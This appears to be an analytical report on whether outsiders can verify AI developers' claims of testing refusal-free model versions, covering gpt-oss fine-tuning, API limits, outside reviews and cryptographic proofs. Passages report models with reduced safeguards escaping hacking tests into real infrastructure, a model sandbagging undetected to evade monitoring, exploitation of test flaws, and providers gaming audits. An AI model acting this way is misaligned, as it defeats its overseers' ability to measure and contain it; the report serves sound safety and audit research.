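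Wallace and colleagues ran all their tests on a near-final checkpoint, which they say had similar capabilities to the finished model. This is a smaller concern than the o1 checkpoint was, because nobody has suggested that the gpt-oss checkpoint was much weaker. Using this checkpoint may explain why fine-tuned gpt-oss scores one point above o3 on hands-on knowledge in the paper but below o3 in the model card. The researchers warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

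Some features of the study could instead have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The researchers trained it on problems chosen to resemble the tests, so part of any gain in its scores may have come from practice on similar questions. Most of the tests also measure single steps in harmless work, and someone who can spot an error in a written protocol may still fail to carry out the experiment in a lab.

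OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see whether it would add to the danger from open-weight models that people could already download. It concluded that the release would not significantly advance the frontier. The researchers had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models or given them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Equal treatment would probably have made the rivals look stronger, which would have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion.

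However, the model card slightly overstates the conclusion. Its introduction says that on most tests, an existing open model's ordinary performance comes close to that of fine-tuned gpt-oss. The paper instead makes this claim about the released gpt-oss without a browser, and says that the fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison.

The researchers acknowledge that comparing each release with earlier ones also has a weakness. If every developer adds only slightly to what is already public, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one seeming responsible. Developers therefore also have to assess how dangerous their models are in absolute terms.

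OpenAI describes its biology tests as showing the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but the tests can't establish an upper bound. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, and it repeats this point for hacking in the card. The study is better described as a serious attempt at the worst case by one well-equipped team in 2025. OpenAI also had outside experts, including METR (2025), review its method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, for example by adding more training on faulty lab procedures and a new test of them. It did not release the fine-tuned models, but anyone with enough computing power can retrain the public weights and try to beat their scores.

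### What has changed since

The study is now a poor guide to the strongest models. In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance.

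Biology scores have risen too. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert score on questions about errors in unpublished protocols, but GPT-6 Astra exceeded it, even with its refusals counted as failures. Questions about published protocols have proved harder, and Astra was still below the expert score on those.

Fine-tuning can't change the rating of a model that has already reached the highest level, as Astra has for hacking. It would be most informative for a model just below a threshold. The gpt-oss result helps little in that case because it doesn't show how much a far stronger model would gain from the same training. Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method for future open-weight releases, which would require repeating the training for each new model.

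OpenAI's rules for such tests may also change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, but includes no commitment to test versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

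Such tests have also become more dangerous to run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models with reduced safeguards escaped from the company's internal hacking tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Training a model that capable to be even better at hacking would increase the risk, so a developer would need much stronger isolation than a study of gpt-oss required.

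## Why can't an outsider confirm the claim through an API?

An outsider can't confirm the claim because the developer never gives the public access to the version it says it tested. Anyone can query a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive its replies. But those replies come from the released model, and the claim is about a test the developer says it ran internally, usually before the release, on a different set of weights.

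### What an outsider can observe

An outsider mostly sees text. Developers may also show some of a model's reasoning, though not always in full. Anthropic's API, for example, offers summaries, which could leave out the kind of reasoning that helped Anthropic find the reluctance in helpful-only Mythos 5.

Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. With these, a tester can see how likely the model is to choose each answer to a multiple-choice question without asking it many times and counting the answers.

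Developers have been withdrawing access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists none for GPT-6 Astra, and customers also can't adjust how randomly the model picks its words. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user could get probabilities from those two earlier models only with reasoning turned off, and no one would test for dangerous abilities that way. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers whose software was written for OpenAI's models, lists requests for probabilities as "ignored".

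A few developers also offer fine-tuning services, which are the closest an outsider can come to making a helpful-only version of a closed model.

### Two developers with the same product

Two developers could release identical models behind identical classifiers and publish the same system card, even if only one of them had done the testing. That developer might have trained a copy of its model to comply with every request, spent a month testing the copy on weapons questions, and kept it private. Any prompt would have the same chance of getting any given reply from either company, so no number of prompts could reveal which one did the testing.

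The same point can be put in terms of odds, as in Kaur's calculation. Replies from the API should change a reader's odds that the developer ran the tests by the factor

P(replies | tests were run) / P(replies | tests were not run)

For these two developers, the factor is exactly 1, whether the outsider sends ten prompts or ten million.

Testing may change the product in ways an outsider can detect. For example, a developer that discovers its helpful-only model is good at virology may build stricter biology classifiers. But a company can also add classifiers as a precaution, or because its last model needed them, so strict classifiers are weak evidence of testing, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

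Outsiders struggle even to check which model is answering them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could bill customers for one model while secretly using a cheaper one, and evade detection by mixing answers from both or recognising test questions. Detection has since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider swapped in another model for 10% of requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, such methods need responses to examine, and members of the public never receive any from the helpful-only version.

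### Refuting a score is easier than confirming it

Suppose a developer reports that its helpful-only version scored 45% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and an outsider gives the same test to the released model.

If the outsider gets 60%, then 45% was not the most the model could do, because the released model scored higher even with its refusals in place. The developer's reassuring verdict was wrong if its threshold was 50%, but may still hold, with a much smaller margin, if the threshold was 80%.

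But the developer may have run its test exactly as described. It may have used an early snapshot, or given the model less time and worse tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The outsider's 60% therefore refutes a capability claim ("this model can't do better than 45%") but not the process claim ("we tested a helpful-only version").

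Even refuting the claim takes some care. If the two scores are independent, a 15-point gap on a test of 200 questions is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. On 40 questions, the same gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the two versions could easily be equally good. The successes also have to be genuine. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. A model may also have seen published questions in training, or may find the answers online during the test.

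If the outsider gets 20%, that is almost no evidence about whether the developer's figure of 45% is accurate. If the released model refused half the questions, its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%, a range that includes 45%. If it refused only 10% of them, refusals could explain a score of up to 30%, and something else must explain the rest of the gap. Poor prompting and missing tools are the obvious possibilities. But the outsider would have just as much trouble contradicting a developer that had made up the 45%.

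An outsider who gets exactly 45% hasn't confirmed the claim either. On questions that the released model rarely refuses, it and the helpful-only version should score about the same. A developer that had tested only the released model and mislabelled the result could have published the same number.

Because the public can use the released model, an outsider can check some of a system card's claims about it, such as how often it refuses requests. If the card lists a refusal rate of 95% on a public set of harmful requests and the outsider measures 60%, either the developer or the outsider has made a mistake, or the product has changed.

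### Practical obstacles

Outsiders often can't run the same test. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because models may have memorised public ones. This is good advice for measuring ability, but it means outsiders can't repeat the most trustworthy tests. They may also lack the grader, and two graders can easily disagree about a long written answer on laboratory work.

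An outsider who has the questions still has to get them past the safeguards. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 blocked Anthropic's own hacking tests and would presumably block an outside researcher's too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may prevent statistically significant results. OpenAI also monitors supported agent work by GPT-6 Astra, and a check can stop a conversation for review.

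Researchers who try repeatedly can lose their accounts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic gave safety researchers free API credit, typically $1,000, but its standard usage policies still applied. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on seven major AI companies, found their rules for independent evaluation "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers working in good faith had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk breaking the rules and losing their accounts.

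Some organisations can apply for less restricted or specialised models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind for biology in October 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber for security work in November, and offers such models to approved specialists. A good result from GPT-6 Cyber would show what that model can do, but not whether OpenAI had tested a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra.

The model behind an API can also change. OpenAI regularly updates "chat-latest", the name under which developers can use ChatGPT's model, so two people who test it a month apart may be testing different models. Even a model with a fixed name can behave differently after a bug fix. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested either model on the virology questions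 with images during those three days might have got a misleadingly low score.

Developers eventually remove models from their APIs. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, though it says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access for longer. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 for comparison in its gpt-oss study, and after the shutdown most outsiders won't be able to test even the ordinary version. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to the same model important for independent replication, but most users have no right to it.

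### What fine-tuning services allow

An outsider could use a fine-tuning service to train a copy of the released model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, then run the dangerous-capability test on that copy and compare the score with the developer's.

However, outsiders mostly can't fine-tune the newest and strongest models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training on example answers, lists only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not Google's most capable models. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a lab's employees and outsiders can use may grow, and fine-tuning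 seems to be an example.

Developers also screen what customers do with the service. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences: filtering the training data, testing the finished model, and moderating its use. Microsoft stops a training job if it finds too much harmful content in the data. If the job goes ahead, Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an OpenAI customer reports that the company rejected a training file even though its public moderation tool had checked every example and flagged none. Another customer's log, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, includes a check that OpenAI runs after training, apparently to test for refusals.

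These checks are sensible, since an attacker would want the same thing as the researcher. But they probably hinder honest researchers more than attackers, because an honest researcher will stop when the company rejects a file, while an attacker may try to disguise the data.

Suppose the researcher manages to fine-tune away the refusals anyway, and the resulting model scores 60%. That score is better evidence about the worst case than the released model's score, and it would refute a 45% ceiling. But the researcher made this helpful-only version, so its existence doesn't show that the developer ever made one.

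### Which obstacles would more access remove?

More access would solve most of the practical problems, but it would not show whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run. Suppose a company let a researcher query its helpful-only version with the classifiers off and no limit on requests. The researcher could measure what that version can do, but the company might have made it only in response to the request and never have tested such a version before release.

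| Obstacle | What would remove it | What an outsider still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Queries to the helpful-only version with classifiers off | Whether the developer tested this version before release |
| Usage terms and bans | Written permission to run dangerous tests | What the developer did |
| Unpublished questions and graders | A confidential copy of both | Whether the developer ran them as described |
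| Models that change or disappear | A frozen copy of each version | When the developer made and tested the helpful-only one |
| Too little time or computing power | A larger budget | Whether an even larger one would raise the score |
| No view of the original test | Logs, training records and interviews with staff | Whether the records are complete and genuine |

Only the last row matters for a process claim, and the only addition to a developer's public API that would help with it is publishing the records there.

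### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discuss several of these limits as part of a broader argument about auditing AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four types of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its code, training data, methods and internal results.

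Black-box tests, such as queries through an API, can show that failures exist but can't rule them out. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a finite set of queries can't guarantee the absence of failures without further assumptions. An auditor with black-box access also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

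White-box access helps most with capability claims. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can look for dormant abilities, and one who can see its internal activity may find signs of knowledge that its answers don't reveal, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect. White-box access would not show whether the developer ran a particular test. In their classification, only outside-the-box access allows an auditor to evaluate the developer's methods. To check a company's claim that it tested a helpful-only version, an auditor would learn more from the test logs than from the model's weights.

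Not everyone thinks deeper access should be the priority. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It says black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. It leaves open when auditors need more.

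That faithfulness is a drawback for estimating the worst case, because the behaviour that the test reproduces includes the refusals.

Charnock and colleagues count querying a helpful-only version as black-box access, since the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. Black-box access in this sense could give a much better estimate of dangerous ability than the public gets today. So for capability claims, much of the problem is which model the company makes available, and an auditor could make progress without seeing any weights. It also means a reader who sees "black-box" in a report on an outside test can't tell from that word whether the model could refuse.

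Research since 2024 has mostly strengthened the case against relying on queries alone. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently under some hidden condition that is rare in testing and common in real use. Let m be the number of test prompts and ε the chance that any one of them meets the condition. The paper proves that no black-box tester can reliably estimate the risk from such a model when the expected number of encounters, mε, stays small. If one prompt in 10,000 meets the condition, for instance, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of never meeting it:

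(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained are an extreme example, because a tester is very unlikely to guess the password. This worst-case result gives no reason to think that any released model is built this way.

Other researchers have studied companies that cheat on fairness audits, which check whether a model treats groups of people equally. According to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), earlier work showed that a company can present a compliant model during an audit and then deploy a different one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider may need to change only a few answers to pass. It proposes a procedure that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the audit questions. The provider would then have to change many more answers, which would increase its risk of detection.

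A developer could use the same trick to keep a model's capability score low, by recognising an outsider's test questions and making the model answer them badly. This research contains no evidence that any AI company has done so. A procedure that prevented it would make an outsider's results more trustworthy, but they would still apply only to the model the company chose to provide.

### Why developers withhold helpful-only versions

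*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes developers' restrictions on their models to commercial concerns and growing concerns about misuse. The main argument for withholding helpful-only versions is that they could be misused.

The risk of misuse is a decisive reason not to offer the public a version without refusals and safeguards, because it would help anyone with any request. Ordinary monitoring would be less effective, because a legitimate tester's requests look just like an attacker's. Even an approved tester could misuse the model, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it for a cyberattack.

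A company has less reason to withhold a helpful-only model from a few testers it has vetted, because it can give them temporary accounts and record everything they do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors get public or production-ready models by default, but that the company provides helpful-only models under strict security when an evaluation requires them.

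Some kinds of access carry a greater risk of leaks than others. A person who sends prompts to a helpful-only version on the company's servers doesn't receive its weights. Token probabilities are riskier because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design, so developers have a legitimate reason to withhold them. Testers might also leak dangerous answers or working methods of bypassing safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that controlled interfaces, secure on-site rooms and legal duties of confidentiality can reduce such risks to about the level companies already accept from their own employees. The precedents they cite include financial auditors and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. But the researchers doubt that companies could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as employees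 without outside legal backing.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding training data and methods than for withholding a helpful-only version, which reveals little about how the company built it. Companies also have a motive to avoid deeper audits, which Casper and colleagues suggest could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so damage a company's reputation or lead to legal liability. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often just before a release.

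None of these reasons explains why developers disclose so little about the tests in their system cards. A developer could publish a complete process claim, including details such as the snapshot and the remaining refusal rate, without giving anyone access to a dangerous model or revealing much of value to a competitor. Outsiders still couldn't verify those details through an API, but the developer would be committed to specific claims that an auditor, a regulator or a former employee could later contradict.

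## What do invited testers and technical proofs add?

A company can let an outside tester use its helpful-only model, which the public cannot access. The tester can then confirm that this model exists and measure what it can do. Confirming that the company ran its own tests on the model is harder, because the tester would need access to the company's records. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a particular test ran on a particular model without revealing either, but they are still hard to use on large models.

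### What a company can give a tester

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time to do the work.

One scheme describes testers' access to a model on a scale from black-box to white-box. Even black-box testers can get much more than customers do. The company can give them a helpful-only version, snapshots from different points in training and the model's unedited reasoning, and it can turn off the classifiers. In this scheme, grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data without moderation.

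Developers can give invited testers information about the training data, the product's set-up, the safeguards, and their own evaluations. Information about the evaluations matters most for checking a claim about the testing process. At the minimal level, a tester gets only assertions about those evaluations. For example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the comprehensive level, a tester can read the full internal reports and transcripts.

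Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, abbreviated AL.

| Level | Access to the model | What the tester learns about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to a helpful-only version | What the developer asserts | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and token probabilities | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
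| AL3 | Also internal activity and custom training methods | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The lowest access level, AL1, includes access to a helpful-only version of the model, but the records that would show whether the developer tested such a version are reserved for the highest level. A company could therefore fully meet AL1 while the tester still had only the company's word about what testing it had done. The researchers think leading companies could offer AL2 today. As far as they could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

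Testers often get less time than any of the levels specifies. Those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But during a longer test, the developer may keep training the model, so the version it releases may be quite different from the one tested.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require covered companies to report how they assess serious risks.

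### The same tester with and without refusals

SecureBio tested two OpenAI models in 2026 under different conditions, and its reports show how much the version matters.

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two snapshots of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off its biology classifiers, but the model still had its refusal training. The model refused none of SecureBio's practical virology questions and scored 52% on them. However, it refused protein-design tasks so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts. Three scientists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the snapshots. Two of them had trouble finding out how much the model knew about their own specialities because it tended to refuse questions about them.

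Some of the refusals contained useful answers. The model would decline to recommend a design tool for a risky purpose, then list several correct tools as general information. On one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. Whether refusals are scored as failures, as successes or not at all, the scoring treats each response as either a refusal or an attempt, but these responses were both.

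Two months later, OpenAI supplied both a launch candidate and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which gave SecureBio a better way to measure ability. When SecureBio asked for DNA designs that would get past synthesis companies' screening, the launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version set a new record, and on most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

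This kind of report can distinguish a company that made a helpful-only version from one with an identical product that didn't, because a company can't lend a version it doesn't have. It is good evidence that OpenAI had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI itself tested that version, since the company could have made it only for outsiders.

SecureBio also had to take some things on trust. It had access to several snapshots and reports on one that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate, along with a railfree version of it. A tester can partly check such a statement by counting refusals to see whether a version is helpful-only and, after the launch, by giving the public model the same harmless questions to see whether the scores match. But API responses don't identify the weights that produced them, so the tester can't rule out that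 the company's own tests used a different snapshot, or that the railfree version was weaker than the one the company kept. Nothing in SecureBio's reports suggests that either happened.

SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks for model snapshots without filters or safety fine-tuning, discloses which configurations it received and for how long, and states publicly when its access was inadequate. OpenAI recommends that outside reports specify the safeguards on the system and how many results were compromised by refusals. A reader can expect this information, so has reason to be more cautious about a report that omits it.

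Outside testers are also less independent in how they draw out a model's abilities than in how they score them. OpenAI gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models. SecureBio received suggestions for GPT-5.6 Sol but chose its own methods. This advice helps because the developer knows the model best, but a tester who follows it may miss whatever the developer missed.

Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers notice when it is deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI has given several organisations access to it for that purpose. This access may be becoming less useful, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when pushed to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to do so.

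### Testers who got a different version

Anthropic writes that outside evaluators test versions of its models "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This shows that outsiders sometimes get a version without refusal training, but it doesn't show which version of Claude Mythos 5.1 each evaluator had.

METR's statement in the same system card is otherwise more specific, but it leaves out whether the model's refusals had been removed. METR had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, half the time that Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level calls for. The omission probably matters little, because METR was studying whether the model could automate AI research, where refusals should be rare.

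METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. It ran only three tests of its own. The model did much better than Anthropic's earlier public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR says it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Its agreement with Anthropic that the model can't fully automate research therefore rests partly on Anthropic's own data.

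Government institutes have had deeper access to some models. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI models with the cybersecurity classifiers off, according to OpenAI. The company mentions only the classifiers, so the models may still have had their refusal training. It disclosed this test while describing incidents during outside testing. In another of those incidents, the security firm Irregular meant to isolate the models it was testing, but a configuration error let them reach the public internet. Each additional tester adds another chance of such a mistake, which is a fair reason for companies to limit who gets the most dangerous versions.

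Testers who get access to one model aren't guaranteed access to the next. By September 2025, Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year later, the company reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-launch testing of Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the United States had temporarily restricted exports of the previous models in June. It also cites a Financial Times report that UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

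Competitors may make good testers because they have expertise and little reason to be lenient. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both already on sale, through a public API. The companies relaxed only "some model-external safeguards", which left the refusal training in place.

That suited the exercise, which was about how the models tended to behave. One set of tests, for example, measured how well their built-in refusals resisted jailbreaks, and a helpful-only version has no such refusals to test. But the exchange therefore provided no evidence about what either company's models could do without refusals, or about whether either company had tested that.

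### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

An outsider can also examine the developer's work instead of the model. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning experiment on its open-weight gpt-oss model. OpenAI says it asked for the review because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment.

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts, then met the researchers to ask questions. The transcripts came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had first tried the method. OpenAI considered the reviewers' recommendations when it ran the gpt-oss experiments, and METR then checked the published paper to see what had changed. METR therefore saw detailed evidence that OpenAI had a working method and had used it on o4-mini,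 but METR does not describe comparable transcripts for gpt-oss.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the review. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI didn't ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a biology company that retrains the model and publishes the result.

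Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the test on errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests METR considered, so this test could have decided how OpenAI classified a model. OpenAI fixed a fault that had made the test's scores too high and reran the test on every model.

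METR's own count of what OpenAI implemented is as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None were urgent | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

This adds up to 8 of 17, while OpenAI counts 9. METR doesn't explain the difference, but it classes the remaining urgent recommendation as partly addressed, and the totals would match if OpenAI counted that one as adopted. METR was fairly generous elsewhere. It had asked for graphs of how performance changes with more computation in both biology and hacking, and counted this as done when OpenAI provided a graph for only one test.

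OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation that mattered most for judging its conclusion. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with a justification. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

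Registering a threshold in advance is meant to prevent anyone from moving it after seeing the scores. If outsiders can see neither the threshold nor the date it was registered, they have only the company's word that the threshold didn't change. METR suggested publishing the thresholds, or at least sharing updates with outside reviewers before testing starts.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it did remove one passage, in which METR mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper while discussing the criteria for High. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the draft and the paper differed on something relevant to the thresholds, but not what it was.

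METR's review is still better evidence that OpenAI did the fine-tuning it described than any number of API queries would be. To deceive METR, OpenAI would have had to invent a consistent set of methods, data descriptions and transcripts, then answer experts' questions about them. The review is weaker evidence that gpt-oss falls below the High threshold, because METR could not examine where that threshold was.

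### Who controls what testers publish

The restrictions on METR were not unusual. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which require testers to get its written approval before publishing research. Under these agreements, the outputs of any model or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the public are confidential. Developers do not normally release helpful-only versions, so results from one would stay confidential even after the ordinary model is released, unless OpenAI agreed to their publication. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

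OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

SecureBio says developers can identify confidential business information for removal but have no authority to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. OpenAI's excerpts go further and give the company approval over the whole publication, though they don't show that it has ever used this power to suppress a bad result. Readers can't tell how many reports went unpublished, so the absence of complaints from testers is weak evidence that a developer's tests were sound. A tester's published statement that it had a helpful-only version, with dates and refusal counts, is much stronger evidence.

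### Proving which model took the test

Even a well-placed tester may have to trust the developer about which weights it is testing. Cryptography offers several ways to reduce that dependence. Charnock and colleagues mention two, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which they say could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information. Both work best with a cryptographic commitment, which is a simpler tool.

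A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

1. Before the test, it combines the weights w with a long random number r, computes the fingerprint c = H(w, r), and publishes c.
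2. It publishes similar fingerprints for the questions, the grading rules and the settings.
3. It runs the test and reports the score.
4. Later, an auditor receives w and r in confidence, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it equals c.

If the fingerprints match, the developer had exactly those weights when it published the commitment c and has not swapped them since. The auditor can also rerun the test on them. But the commitment alone doesn't show that the developer originally ran the test.

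The same method would work for secret thresholds. OpenAI could have published the fingerprint of a file with its biology thresholds before testing gpt-oss, and shown the file to METR afterwards. The random number is essential for such a short file, because otherwise anyone could discover the thresholds by calculating the fingerprints of likely ones until one matched.

The developer has to publish the fingerprint before the test, because it can't create proof afterwards that it used a particular snapshot on a particular date. It also has to say in advance what each fingerprint is for. Otherwise, it could publish fingerprints of ten versions of a model and later reveal only the one with the most convenient score.

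### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner look inside or interfere. A developer and an outside tester who don't fully trust each other could use one.

1. They agree on a test program, inspect it, and each compute its fingerprint.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
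3. The tester checks the signature, then sends the questions in encrypted form so that only the enclave can read them. The developer sends the weights in the same way.
4. The program checks that the weights match the published commitment c, runs the test, and releases the score with a signature.

The enclave hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Its signed result shows that a known program ran on the weights the developer committed to and produced that score. If the program also counts refusals, the result verifies the remaining refusal rate in the same way. The developer could also commit to the released model and have the enclave run both versions on a set of harmless questions, which would show how closely they match.

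The guarantee depends on the manufacturer and on the physical security of the machine. Researchers have broken into some enclaves, and here the party with a motive to cheat might own the hardware. The largest models also need many chips, so the protection has to cover every chip and the connections between them. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

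### Proving it with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Here, the developer would prove that it knows weights that match commitment c and that produce answers scoring 45% on these questions.

To prove that a particular model produced a test score, the developer first expresses the calculation, from the questions to the final score, as an enormous set of equations. It then runs the model to get the values that solve the equations, and uses them to generate a short proof. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing about the model's weights. A developer that had used different weights or changed an answer would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

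Models usually generate text partly at random, so the proof also has to fix the source of that randomness. Otherwise the developer could run the test with many random sequences and prove only the result with the lowest score.

Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Suppose a test takes a day to run, and proving each response takes 1,000 times as much computation as producing it. On the same hardware, the full proof would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

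Spot checks could make this more practical. The developer would commit to all 2,000 responses, and only then would an auditor pick some at random for it to prove. If a share f of the responses is fake and the auditor picks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

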